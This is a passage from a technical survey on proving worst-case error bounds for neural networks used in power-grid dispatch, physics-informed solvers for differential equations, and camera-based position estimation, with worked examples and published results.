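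Across all seven grids, the proved breaches were on average 6.7 times as large as the sampled ones, and for the lines of the 118-bus grid they were 32.7 times as large. For distance and excess cost, the average ratio was 8.5 and the largest was 37.9. The worst generator breach on the 118-bus grid was almost a quarter of that grid's maximum demand, although the network's average error was only 0.31% of the generators' range. On the 57-bus grid, the proof showed that no demand in the domain makes the network overload a line, which sampling could not have established.

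The distance can reach 266%, even though a generator can only go from zero to full output, because the network does not predict the output of one generator, called the slack generator. That generator gets whatever the others leave over, like A in the example, so their errors can add up there. About half of the worst generator breaches occurred at the slack generator.

The worst cases lay at the boundary of the input domain. Random sampling is bad at finding them because the 118-bus grid has 99 loads, and the chance that 99 independent loads all fall in the outer tenth of their ranges at once is 1 in 10⁹⁹. Real loads tend to rise and fall together, so some of these extreme combinations may never occur in operation, but the certificate still covers them.

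Training a network on a wider domain than it will be used in reduces the problem. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the certified range of each load from 60–100% to 68–92% without retraining, every worst case on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell to less than a fifth of its original value. The guarantee then holds only while all loads stay within the narrower range.

One shortcut weakens these proofs. To keep the program small, the researchers fixed every unit that was always on or always off in their samples, which was more than half of the units. But a unit that is off in 100,000 samples could still switch on in an unsampled corner of the domain, where the worst cases tend to be. The program would then describe a slightly different network from the trained one. A verifier can avoid this gap by using proved bounds on each unit's input to identify the units that really are fixed.

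Specialised verifiers can handle larger networks. In their 2023 work on graphics processors, Chevalier and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on a network with 1,000 units for a 300-bus grid, with loads varying by up to 25% either way. They wanted to know whether any of 68 generators could exceed its upper limit. To ask about all of them at once, they added layers that compute the smallest remaining margin, using the identity

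min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q)

for one pair of margins after another. The verifier found a breach of the actual limits in about six seconds. It proved the absence of breaches only after the researchers had raised all the limits by 20%, and this took 18 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi had not finished after an hour. The certificate therefore says that no generator will exceed its real limit by more than 20%.

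Those generator limits apply directly to the network's outputs. Checking line flows and line outages also requires the grid's equations, which α,β-CROWN could not accept. Chevalier and colleagues worked out how to add linear equations to the verifier's bounds but tested the idea only on a 4-bus grid with a network of four units. Without branching, the bound was tight enough to prove two of six true properties.

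### When the equations are quadratic

With the AC equations, the ground truth is no longer linear, and the methods above stop working or slow down drastically. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022, revised 2024), Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis go back from optimal power flow to the power flow equations themselves. Their networks take the voltages x as input and predict the power entering the grid at each bus, the squared currents and the squared voltage magnitudes. Each correct output is a quadratic function f(x), a weighted sum of products of two voltages. They aim to find the largest underestimate, f(x) − network(x), and the largest overestimate, network(x) − f(x).

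Their method, Sequential Targeted Tightening, can be illustrated with the stopping-distance network from the first section, N(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), which approximates x² between 0 and 2. N(x) never falls below x² on this interval, so the task is to prove that the largest value of x² − N(x) is 0.

The first step is to write the exact problem. As before, z is the output of the second unit, and a is 1 if that unit is on and 0 if it is off. On this domain N(x) = x + 2z, so the solver has to maximise x² − x − 2z. This is a mixed-integer quadratic program. It is hard because a can't vary smoothly and because x² curves upward, so following the slope may lead to a peak that is not the highest.

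**Step 2** relaxes the problem. It replaces x² with a new variable X, which makes the objective X − x − 2z linear, and lets a take any value from 0 to 1. To keep X and x partly connected, it requires the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, X) to be positive semidefinite, which here means X ≥ x². The result is a semidefinite program, which solvers handle much more easily. In a real grid, X is a matrix with one entry for every product of two voltages. The relaxation is so loose that X can grow without limit, so the first bound is infinite.

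**Step 3 adds a cut.** Since x and 2 − x are both non-negative, their product x(2 − x) is too, which gives X ≤ 2x. Constraints made this way are called Sherali–Adams cuts. This one lowers the bound from infinity to 1, which the solver reaches at x = 1 and X = 2.

**Step 4: add the cuts that the current solution violates.** X should be 1 when x is 1, so the solution is still false. The encoding implies that x lies between a and a + 1, so (x − a)(a + 1 − x) ≥ 0. Multiply this out, use a² = a, and write W for the product ax:

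X ≤ x − 2a + 2W

Multiplying z ≥ x − 1 by a gives a second cut, because az = z whether the unit is on or off:

z ≥ W − a

Together they give X − x − 2z ≤ 2(W − a − z) ≤ 0. The bound is now 0, which is exact.

A real problem has far too many possible cuts to use them all. One output of the 14-bus grid involved 398 linear constraints, and so 158,404 products. The procedure starts with a few of these, solves the relaxed problem, adds the products that the solution violates most, and solves again. In one run, adding eight cuts in each of four rounds also eliminated the violations of about 2,500 other products. Every round gives a valid bound that is no higher than the last, so the user can stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

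Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis ran ten rounds on each problem, with loads varying by up to 50%. They then gave Gurobi the same time on the exact program. The table gives the mean ratio of Gurobi's bound to theirs for five well-connected buses per grid, with the range in brackets. A ratio above 1 means their method gave the tighter bound. Reactive power is the part of the power that oscillates between source and load without doing work.

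| Grid | Network units | Ratio, active power | Ratio, reactive power | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 25 | 10.1 (0.98–24) | 8.5 (1.5–13.2) | 12 |
| 57 buses | 50 | 3.7 (0.29–8.0) | 2.1 (0.37–6.5) | 274–325 |
| 118 buses | 75 | 2.2 (0.48–5.9) | 0.91 (0.4–1.8) | 773–836 |
| 200 buses | 100 | 949 (5.4–1,880) | 273 (1.8–617) | 2,297–2,560 |

The means somewhat overstate the new method's advantage. If it wins one comparison by a factor of 3.4 and loses another by the same factor, the two ratios average about 1.8, not 1. Gurobi also has a clear advantage when the function being maximised curves downward, as it does for overestimates of the squared voltage. In one such case on the 57-bus grid, Gurobi found the exact answer almost a hundred times faster.

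An operator can't tell from the ratios whether any of these networks is accurate enough, because a bound hundreds of times tighter than a very loose one may still be too loose to use. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis leave the absolute size of the bounds out of their analysis because it depends on how the network was trained and what it is used for. The method also ran into numerical trouble on several problems, and they don't expect it to work on much larger grids without a different relaxation.

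Giraud and colleagues reached 793 buses with a different method, a version of α,β-CROWN that can also split quadratic functions into pieces. Their network predicts all the voltages, and the line flows and generator outputs are calculated from them. For a network trained to keep its proved bounds small, the largest voltage breach among 5,000 test states was 0.05 of the nominal voltage, and the proved bound was 0.35. For an ordinarily trained network, the two figures were 0.01 and 53. The second bound is useless because no real grid could exceed its voltage limits by 53 times the nominal voltage.

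In the DC study, the solver returned an input for each proved worst case, so the gap between the sampled and proved worst cases was mostly real error that sampling had missed. In the AC study, much of the gap may come from loose bounds, because the bounds stayed large even when Giraud and colleagues shrank the domain almost to a single state. They think 0.35 may still be too high for wide operational use.

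A certificate on limits also doesn't guarantee that the predicted state delivers the requested power to each load. For the 793-bus network with the smaller bounds, the active power implied by the predicted voltages differed from the requested power at each load by about 15% on average. These differences largely cancelled across the grid, leaving a total mismatch of 1.3%. The proof therefore bounds the voltages of a state that would give many customers too much or too little power.

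### A correct proof about the wrong grid

Suppose two parallel lines carry 100 MW between them, and each has a limit of 52 MW. The operator's database lists them as identical, so each should carry 50 MW. A neural network and its verifier both use this database, and the verifier proves that no line is overloaded. But one line's actual reactance is 20% lower than recorded. Reactance determines how flow divides in the DC model, so that line carries 55.6 MW, which is over its limit, and the other carries 44.4 MW. If the second line is out of service, the first carries all 100 MW.

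Comparing the network with the equations can't reveal this mistake because the training examples came from the same equations. A network that reproduces the equations perfectly has a proved error of zero relative to them but is still wrong by 5.6 MW. As with the wet road in the first section, the operator also needs a bound on the error in the equations, which here means measuring the lines. An incorrect load measurement causes a similar problem because the network may find the right dispatch for the measured demand when the actual demand is different.

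Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed grid layout, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis use fixed line properties. One could instead let the line properties vary within a range and prove the bound for every value in that range. This makes even the DC problem harder, because the flow is the product of a line property and an angle difference, and the equation is no longer linear if both can vary.

Some newer work allows for changes in the grid. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for graph neural networks, which take the grid's layout and line properties as part of their input. The verifier can compute the possible outputs when data about buses and lines are both uncertain. However, the reported test, on a 24-bus grid, varied only the bus data, and Tumlin and colleagues describe their tests as demonstrations of feasibility. Knowing the range of outputs for uncertain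 lines is also not enough for an operator, because the correct answer changes with the lines too.

*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses one neural network to assess stability across many grid layouts. It combines formal proofs for small grids with empirical checks for medium-sized ones, and argues that together they make a guarantee for the medium-sized grids "almost assured". This is an extrapolation, since a proof for a small grid does not by itself extend to a larger one.

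In another application, the network changes the grid's layout by switching off lines to reduce wildfire risk. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, asked how much demand would go unserved in the worst case if the operator then adjusted the generators as well as possible. For all twelve networks they tested, optimisation found a worse case than 100 random samples did, and for one network on a 24-bus grid it found 3.6 times as much unserved demand. The result is a stress test rather than a certificate, because it shows that the worst case is at least this bad but gives no upper limit.

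These studies used published test grids. An operator could also check each answer in operation, by computing a lower bound on the optimal cost for the current demand and comparing it with the cost of the network's dispatch. Chen and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to worst-case proofs. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) uses this kind of check and switches to a conventional solver when an answer fails. The operator can then ignore demands that never occur, but the check still relies on the same line data as the proof.

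## From a small equation residual to a bounded true error

A grid solver can compute the correct dispatch for any demand it receives. Many networks in science approximate something harder to get at, the solution of a differential equation, which links an unknown function to its own rates of change. For most such equations nobody has a formula for the solution, so a verifier can't compare the network with it. It can, however, put the network into the equation and see how badly the equation fails. If v(t) is a network meant to solve u′ = −u, its residual is

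r(t) = v′(t) + v(t)

An exact solution has zero residual everywhere. The network is a known function with known derivatives, so a verifier can bound the residual r without knowing the exact solution u.

Physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, learn in a similar way. Training reduces the residual at sampled points in time and space, together with the errors in the starting and boundary values. A small residual at the sampled points proves little about the true error. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) construct functions that are zero at every sample point and rise to 1 in between. As solutions to the equation u = 0, these functions have zero residual at every sample point but a maximum error of 1.

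Something like this happened to a published network for the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread in groundwater. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) found that the largest squared residual was 0.0011 across 10,000 random points and 21.09 across a million. Their tool, ∂-CROWN, extends the linear bounds of CROWN to a network's derivatives. They used it to prove that the squared residual never exceeds 21.34, which took about four weeks of computing on a laptop.

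A certified bound on the residual still does not directly bound the error. For u′ = −u, the residual is in units of u per second, while the error is in units of u. Eiras and colleagues state that their certificates give no formal guarantee about the distance to the true solution. One of their networks, for an equation that describes how alloys separate, had a certified squared residual of 10.84 but an average error of about 0.008.

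### The same residual in two equations

Suppose a verifier has proved that |r(t)| ≤ 0.01 at all times, and that the network starts at exactly the right value. Write d = v − u for the true error. The network satisfies v′ = −v + r and the solution satisfies u′ = −u, so subtracting gives

d′ = −d + r, with d(0) = 0

The solution of this equation is

d(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) r(s) ds

The residual at each moment adds a little error, which then decays. Replacing |r| with its upper bound gives |d(t)| ≤ 0.01(1 − e^(−t)), so the error never exceeds 0.01.

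For u′ = u, the same steps give d′ = d + r. Earlier errors now grow, and the bound is |d(t)| ≤ 0.01(e^t − 1), which is about 1.47 at t = 5 and about 220 at t = 10. A network with a constant residual of 0.01 reaches this bound exactly. Two networks can therefore have identical residual certificates but error bounds at t = 5 that differ by a factor of almost 150.

Which network is more useful depends on what the user needs. If both solutions start at 1, the growing one reaches 148 by t = 5, and an error of 1.47 is only 1% of that. The decaying one falls to 0.0067, so an error of 0.0099 could exceed the solution itself. But if the growing solution starts at 0, it stays at 0, and the network may still output 1.47.

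### Stability estimates

The calculation that turned the residual into an error is a simple **stability estimate**, a theorem of the form

true error ≤ C × residual

The verifier bounds the residual, but someone still has to prove a value of C for each equation. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) gave early results of this kind for most linear ordinary differential equations, some nonlinear ones and a class of partial differential equations. The unknown in an ordinary differential equation depends on one variable, usually time, and in a partial differential equation it depends on several.

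For an ordinary equation u′ = F(u) there is a general estimate. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of F, the most that F can change per unit of change in u. Mukherjee and colleagues use a classical result, Grönwall's inequality, to show that up to time T

error ≤ (initial error) × e^(LT) + (largest residual) × (e^(LT) − 1)/L

Both F(u) = −u and F(u) = u have L = 1, so this theorem gives an error bound of 1.47 at t = 5 for both. The bound does not depend on the sign of F, although the minus sign kept the error small in the first case. With L = 5 and T = 2, the theorem multiplies the residual by about 4,400, so a residual of 0.01 gives a bound of 44. Mukherjee and colleagues call such bounds practically useless. They suggest dividing the time range into short intervals and using separate constants for each.

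C can also be small. Poisson's equation describes, among other things, the shape of a loaded membrane. On a unit square with its edges fixed, C is 1/8. For a network solving this problem, Mukherjee and colleagues certified a residual of at most 0.032 and boundary errors of at most 0.00002, so the true error is at most 0.0040. They checked this against a known formula and found an actual error of 0.0018.

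*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) first bounds the distance from the network's output to the solution of a finite numerical system, then separately bounds the distance from that solution to the exact one. The second bound needs its own theorem about the equation.

### Certified errors for heat and waves

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, carry out the whole argument for two partial differential equations in one, two and three spatial dimensions:

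- heat: ∂u/∂t = κΔu
- waves: ∂²u/∂t² = c²Δu

Here Δu is the sum of the second derivatives in space. The domain is a unit interval, square or cube, u is zero on its boundary, and time runs from 0 to 1. The starting state is a single sine-shaped bump of height 1. Haugen and colleagues set κ = 0.1 and c = 1. They multiply the network's output by a function that vanishes on the boundary, so the boundary values are exact and the network can fail only to match the starting values or to satisfy the equation.

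The algorithm bounds the residual by cutting space and time into small boxes. In one variable, let r be the residual at the centre of a box and s its slope there. At a distance x from the centre, the residual differs from r + sx by at most Hx²/2, where H is an upper limit on the size of the residual's second derivative in the box. The algorithm finds H by passing derivative bounds through the network layer by layer. The residual already contains second derivatives of the network, so finding H requires bounds on the network's fourth derivatives. The algorithm then squares the bound on the residual, integrates it over each box and adds the results to get a proved limit on the root-mean-square residual.

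Using the slope gives a much tighter proved bound. For the starting values of the one-dimensional heat network, the estimated error was 0.00007. The best bound from a rule that used only the value at each centre was 0.0031, while the rule with slopes gave 0.000073 on the same grid.

The stability estimate holds because the error also obeys the heat equation, with the residual acting as a source of heat. Heat escapes through the cold ends of the rod, so errors fade. For these settings, the slowest pattern decays at a rate of κπ² ≈ 0.99, close to the rate of 1 for u′ = −u. An inequality in the proof limits the root-mean-square error at any moment to the starting error plus 1.007 times the residual, or about 0.0011. The published bound of 0.0051 is larger because it also covers errors in the slope and in the rate of change.

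Waves don't lose energy, so errors in an approximate solution don't fade. But the residual limits how fast the error's energy can grow, so the error bound grows roughly in proportion to time rather than exponentially.

| Equation | Spatial dimensions | Boxes | Estimated residual | Proved residual | Proved error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 | 250,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0051 |
| Heat | 2 | 67.5 million | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0037 |
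| Heat | 3 | over 500 million | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.0056 |
| Waves | 1 | 250,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0279 |
| Waves | 2 | 67.5 million | 0.0067 | 0.0070 | 0.0255 |
| Waves | 3 | 1 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0107 | 0.0399 |

The heat and wave errors combine different quantities, so only rows for the same equation are comparable. Of the three wave networks, the three-dimensional one had the smallest estimated residual but the largest proved error. Its residual is probably close to the estimate, but even a billion boxes were too coarse to prove a bound that small.

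These are averages over space. On its own, a root-mean-square error of 0.005 would allow an error of 0.5 on a ten-thousandth of the rod. For the heat equation, Haugen and colleagues also prove a stronger bound. In one dimension, it limits the root-mean-square slope of the error to 0.0191 at every moment. An error that is zero at both ends of a unit rod can't exceed half its root-mean-square slope, so the error is at most about 0.0096 at every point. In two or three dimensions, a limit on the root-mean-square slope doesn't rule out tall, narrow spikes.

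If the proved error bound exceeds the user's tolerance, the algorithm halves the boxes and tries again. It may never succeed, even for a network that is accurate enough, because C times the exact residual can be larger than the true error.

### Enclosing the solution between two curves

Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, avoid a separate stability constant by looking for two curves that enclose the solution of a single ordinary differential equation, u′ = f(t, u). A lower solution starts at or below the correct initial value, and its slope never exceeds f evaluated on the curve. An upper solution starts at or above that value, and its slope is never less than f evaluated on the curve.

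To cross the upper curve, the true solution would have to rise faster than the curve where they meet. But the solution's slope there is f, and the curve's slope is at least f. Tanaka and Yatabe make this argument rigorous, including the case where the slopes are equal. They prove that if the lower curve stays below the upper one and f is continuous between them, at least one solution stays between them throughout.

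The two growth examples show how far apart the curves must be. If a network v has a residual of at most 0.01, the curves v ± 0.01 meet the conditions for u′ = −u at all times. For u′ = u, a band of constant width generally fails, but v ± 0.01(e^t − 1) works. The method doesn't stop errors from growing, so the band has to widen to contain them.

Tanaka and Yatabe train one network to approximate the solution. Two more networks learn how far below and above that approximation to place the bounds, and neither distance can exceed a chosen width ε. Training penalises violations of the slope conditions only at sampled times, so it doesn't prove that the conditions hold over the whole time range. To check this, the verifier splits the range into about 100 pieces and uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding to bound the violation on each. It halves any piece where the result doesn't settle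 whether the conditions hold. Verification usually takes a few seconds.

A successful check proves that the true solution lies between the two curves, which gives the user an interval at each time that contains the correct value. The theorem does not involve the first network, so a successful check would prove the same thing if the user deleted or retrained that network, or drew the curves by hand. A bound on that network's error follows only because the construction places its output between the same curves, less than ε from each.

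The first test was the logistic equation for population growth, u′ = u(1 − u/2), from u = 0.5 over ten units of time. Even on this equation, many ordinarily trained PINNs settled on wrong curves until Tanaka and Yatabe added a penalty for unstable solutions. After 300 rounds of training, at least 98% of attempts passed verification with ε = 1/64. With ε = 1/128, 13% to 25% passed, and with ε = 1/256, none did. Tanaka and Yatabe also enclosed the solution of a version with growth rates and limits that vary over time, which has no elementary formula.

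Their last example is u′ = t² + u² with u(0) = 0, whose solution becomes infinite slightly after t = 2. To keep the numbers manageable, they wrote u = φ/(2 − t) and enclosed φ up to t = 1.9375. This proves that u is still finite at that point and is at least 14.893. From there on u′ ≥ u², and a solution of u′ = u² that starts at 14.893 becomes infinite after 1/14.893, or about 0.067. The true solution must therefore become infinite between t = 1.9375, where they chose to stop, and t = 2.005.

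All three examples have one unknown quantity. When two quantities interact, such as predators and prey, the slope at the edge of one quantity's band depends on the value of the other, so the simple crossing argument needs further conditions to work.

### Where the method fails

Useful error bounds for chaotic equations over long times require impractically small residuals, because nearby solutions separate exponentially. Even for u′ = u, keeping the error below 0.01 until t = 20 requires a residual below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A sharper theorem can't loosen this requirement, because the errors do grow that fast.

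**Stiff equations**, which mix very fast and slow changes, are a different case, because the network may be accurate even when the bound is enormous. For u′ = −1000u, a residual of 0.01 causes an error of at most 0.00001, but the general formula with L = 1000 gives a bound with more than 400 digits by t = 1. Mukherjee and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with the Van der Pol oscillator, even with constants tailored to short intervals. Over one unit of time, raising the oscillator's stiffness from 1 to 5 increased the network's error against a numerical solution from 0.0003 to 0.0012, and the larger of the two certified bounds from 0.017 to 0.23.

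The main problem with high dimension is the amount of computation. Halving the width of the boxes in each of three spatial dimensions and in time multiplies their number by 16. With 100 divisions per spatial direction and 500 in time, six spatial dimensions would require 5 × 10¹⁴ boxes, a million times as many as the starting grid for the three-dimensional heat equation.

For some equations, the stability estimate is the main difficulty. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite in finite time. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, used a PINN to find a candidate for such a blow-up and converted it into piecewise polynomials. They certified a residual of about 10⁻⁵ on average and 10⁻³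 at most. This does not yet prove that an exact solution exists nearby. The companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026), reduces the missing proof to a large but finite list of estimates that someone still has to certify. Other researchers have announced a blow-up construction for the same equations, developed mostly with language models, but it doesn't supply the stability proof for this candidate.

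Finally, the equation may be wrong, as with the wet road and the wrongly recorded power line. Haugen and colleagues guarantee closeness only to the equation's true solution. Suppose the equation uses κ = 0.1, but a real rod's κ is 0.12. At t = 1, the temperature at the rod's midpoint is 0.306, while the equation gives 0.373. The difference of 0.067 is seven times the largest error that the one-dimensional certificate allows. If measurements confine κ to a range, a verifier can bound the residual for every value in that range, and the stability estimate then covers the real rod too. The verifier can't do this for an effect missing from the equation, such as heat escaping through the rod's sides.

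## When the ground truth reaches the network through a camera

For power flow and heat conduction, an equation determines the correct output for every input. No known equation gives a car's position on the road from the brightness values in its camera image, and labels give that position only for the images someone has labelled.

Yang and Rinard, whose 2019 paper pointed out this gap, also proposed a way around it: starting from the car's position instead of the picture. The position determines both the correct answer and, through the camera, what the picture looks like. If we can compute what the camera would record from each position, we know the ground truth for every one of those pictures.

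### From states to images

The method needs three ingredients:

- The state space S is the set of all situations that the network should handle, such as all positions of the car within its lane.
- The observation process g gives, for each state s, the set g(s) of inputs that the sensor may deliver. It is a set because noise can make two readings of the same state differ.
- The truth function λ gives the correct answer λ(s) for each state.

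An input x is feasible if it lies in g(s) for at least one state s in S. Several states may produce the same input, and then x has several possible correct answers. The worst-case error of a network f at x is its distance from the farthest of them:

e(x) = max |f(x) − λ(s)|, over all s in S with x ∈ g(s)

Suppose a sensor measures the distance to a wall and can be off by up to 0.1 metres. Here λ(s) = s, and g(s) is the interval from s − 0.1 to s + 0.1. A reading of 5 metres is possible at any true distance from 4.9 to 5.1. A network that outputs 5 has a worst-case error of 0.1, and any other output has a larger one. The error therefore includes uncertainty from the sensor, which training cannot remove.

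The ground truth for each feasible input comes from a state, whereas a local robustness proof takes it from a nearby label. The proof therefore depends on g accurately describing the sensor and the scene.

### The Tiler algorithm

Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, bounds the error for all feasible inputs at once. There are infinitely many states, so Tiler works with small regions of the state space, called tiles. The steps below follow one tile of the wall example, for a network that outputs the sensor reading unchanged.

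1. Divide the state space into tiles that together cover it. This tile contains the distances from 5.0 to 5.2 metres.
2. Bound the correct answer on the tile, which gives l = 5.0 and u = 5.2.
3. Find a box that contains every input the sensor can deliver from the tile. The readings lie between 4.9 and 5.3.
4. Use a verifier to bound the network's output over the box. This gives l′ = 4.9 and u′ = 5.3.
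5. Compute the tile's error bound, e = max(u′ − l, u − l′). Both differences are 0.3, so e = 0.3.

The bound is sound because the output is at most u′ and the truth is at least l, so the network can't overestimate by more than u′ − l. The same argument limits underestimates to u − l′. The largest bound over all tiles holds for the whole state space.

This network is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres, so the bound is too high by 0.2 metres, the width of the tile. This happens because Step 5 compares the highest output with the lowest ground truth, although these come from opposite ends of the tile. With tiles 0.02 metres wide, the bound falls to 0.12 metres. Even a perfect network with a perfect sensor would get a bound equal to the tile width.

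Images add another source of looseness in step 3. Suppose a camera has two pixels, and as it moves across a tile, one brightens from 0 to 1 while the other darkens from 1 to 0, so the two always add up to 1. The possible images form a line segment, but the smallest box around them is the full square, which also contains an all-black and an all-white image. A network that adds the two pixels outputs 1 for every possible image, but over the box the verifier can only report that the output lies between 0 and 2.

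### A camera on an idealised road

Yang and Rinard tested Tiler on a simulated road with a centreline and two side lines. If one unit of length is about 5 centimetres, as they suggest, the camera is a metre above the road. Its sideways offset from the centreline varies from −40 to 40 units and its viewing angle from −60° to 60°. A small convolutional network, trained on 130,000 simulated greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, estimates the offset and angle.

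The observation process traces a ray from each pixel through the lens to the point where it meets the road, and the pixel takes the brightness of that point. When the camera moves within a tile, the point sweeps over a patch of road, and the darkest and brightest spots in that patch set the pixel's limits. Brightness changes only across this road, not along it, so the algorithm needs only the leftmost and rightmost points of the patch, which it finds with a short geometric calculation. This gives the exact range of each pixel without sampling.

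Each of the 960,000 tiles measured 0.1 units by 0.1°. For each tile, a solver used the mixed-integer encoding to find the smallest and largest offset and angle that the network could output. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

| | Offset (units) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved worst-case error | 12.66 | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08° |
| Difference between proved and sampled error, in 99% of states | below 1.41 | below 1.9° |

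The proved bound on the offset error is about 63 centimetres, and sampling found an actual error of about 46 centimetres. In 99% of the state space, though, the bound is below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. That percentage counts all positions and angles equally.

The worst-case bound on the offset exceeds the sampled error by 3.54 units. Step 5 can account for at most 0.1 of this, the width of a tile. The samples were only 0.05 apart, so they probably missed little, and most of the difference must come from boxes that contain impossible images.

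Smaller tiles tighten the bounds, but they don't always take longer overall. Yang and Rinard tried tile sides from 0.05 to 0.8, and the total time was shortest at 0.2. Smaller tiles took longer because there were more of them. Larger tiles took longer because their wide pixel ranges left many more ReLUs undecided, which made each problem harder. In a longer version of the paper, they begin with large tiles and split only those that fail or run out of time.

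Even with wise splitting, the number of tiles still depends on the number of state variables. If the camera's height could also vary, in 100 steps, the same fixed grid would have 96 million tiles and take about 1,500 hours. Pitch, road curvature and the position of the sun would each multiply the number of tiles again.

The longer version also deals with noise that has no firm limit. In its second case study, a laser scanner measures distances along 1,024 beams, and a network uses them to decide whether a sign is square, triangular or round. The noise follows a bell curve, and Yang and Rinard widen each beam's range by five standard deviations. The resulting box contains the whole scan with a probability above 99.9%, but up to about one scan in 1,700 falls outside it. A scanner that takes ten scans a second could produce such a scan every three minutes, although the network won't necessarily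 misclassify it.

### When a photograph matches no state

The simulated road has clean lines, even asphalt and a black sky. A photograph of a real road with a shadow, a puddle or another car on it isn't in g(s) for any state s, so the proof doesn't cover it.

It is hard to tell whether a given image is covered, because Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether some camera position could have produced it. But they can easily check whether the image lies in one of the boxes from step 3. If it does, the network's output is within the range proved for that box, so it is close to the output for some feasible image.

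This is useful as a check while the system runs, but it doesn't prove the answer correct. Suppose roadworks have left an old centreline on the road, a metre from the valid one, and the valid one has worn away. The camera's image may then fit into a box that belongs to the wrong position, so that the network's estimate agrees with the model of the road but is wrong by a metre.

### An image model derived from geometry

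*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) lets the camera move and turn in three dimensions, so the state is the camera's pose, given by three coordinates and three angles. The camera looks at a flat target whose shape is known in advance, such as a road sign or runway markings.

Their observation process is a geometric generative model. It has the structure of a neural network but no trained weights, because all its constants come from the camera's specifications and the target's dimensions. For a given pose, the model converts each corner of the target into the camera's coordinates and projects it onto the image. It then switches on every pixel inside the projected outline. A pixel is inside a convex polygon if it lies on the same side of every edge, going around the polygon in order. More complicated targets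 combine several polygons, and the runway markings use 19. The final image is purely black and white.

Six state variables would require far too many tiles for exact optimisation. Santa Cruz and colleagues instead test the trained network on a grid of poses and bound how much worse it can be between them. Let ε be the largest error at any grid pose and η the largest distance from any pose to the nearest grid pose. Let C limit how much the image changes per unit of movement, and let N limit how much the network's estimate changes per unit of change in the image. Then for every pose,

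error ≤ ε + η + C·N·η

The first term is the error at the nearest grid pose. The second is the distance to that pose, and the third is how far the estimate can shift over that distance. To keep N small, Santa Cruz and colleagues penalise large values during training and limit the size of the weights.

For a 14-by-16-inch sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses, with steps of 50 millimetres and 5°. The largest grid error was 375.4 millimetres and N was 0.165. With C = 1, the bound is 375.4 + 50 + 8.3, or 433.7 millimetres. The table gives the results for the sign and for a small-scale copy of the runway markings. Its last column, calculated from the published pose ranges, shows the worst error of a rule that ignores the image and always reports the centre of the permitted region.

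| Target | Distance from camera | Median error | Largest grid error | Stated bound | Always guessing the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.35–1.5 m | 57 mm, 1.7° | 375 mm, 16.0° | 434 mm, 21.8° | 816 mm, 45° |
| Runway markings | 1.2–4.0 m | 128 mm, 2.5° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

The sign's bound is about half of what guessing would guarantee. If the study measures errors as straight-line distances, the bound for the runway markings is worse than guessing, so an engineer who relied only on the guarantee would gain nothing from the image. The network is far more accurate than that for a typical pose. Almost all of the runway bound is ε, the network's actual error at some grid pose, so a finer grid would hardly help. Lowering the bound much would require reducing the network's error at its worst poses.

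Classical geometric methods were usually more precise on the sign. One of them had a median position error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 57 millimetres for the network. But that method gave a usable answer for only 84% of the poses, and some of those answers had the camera's orientation wrong by up to 66°.

### Whether the image determines the pose

No network can recover a pose that the image doesn't determine. If two poses 400 millimetres apart produce the same image, any estimate is wrong by at least 200 millimetres for one of them. Santa Cruz and colleagues call an image model δ-identifiable if poses that produce the same image are never more than δ apart. Their published bound uses η + δ in place of η.

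Symmetry is the most obvious threat. The sign is a triangle with its corners cut off, so it looks the same after a turn of 120°. The study excludes such orientations from the permitted region. The runway's outer rectangle looks the same after half a turn, but the painted numbers distinguish the two orientations.

To estimate δ, Santa Cruz and colleagues compared the images from all grid poses, found no two alike, and set δ to zero. But some movements are too small to change any pixel, so the true δ is above zero. Because the comparison covers only sampled poses, it also doesn't rule out that two distant poses between the grid points share an image. The paper outlines a stricter method based on the camera's equations but doesn't use it.

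The value C = 1 is harder to accept. In this model a pixel is either black or white, so an arbitrarily small movement can flip it, and no finite C can bound that jump. The argument could still work with a proved limit on the number of pixels that flip between a pose and the nearest grid pose, but C = 1 seems too low for that as well. The study measures the distance between two images as the square root of the number of differing pixels, so C = 1 allows 2,500 pixels to flip over 50 millimetres. According to the camera's specifications, moving it 50 millimetres sideways at a distance of 1.5 metres shifts the sign by about 18 pixels in the image, which flips more than 4,000 pixels.

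The practical effect on the sign's bound may be small. The term with C contributes 8 of the 434 millimetres, and a C five times as large would add another 33. But the 434 millimetres are a well-supported estimate rather than a proved bound until someone proves a limit on the flipped pixels.

### Noise, clutter and a real camera

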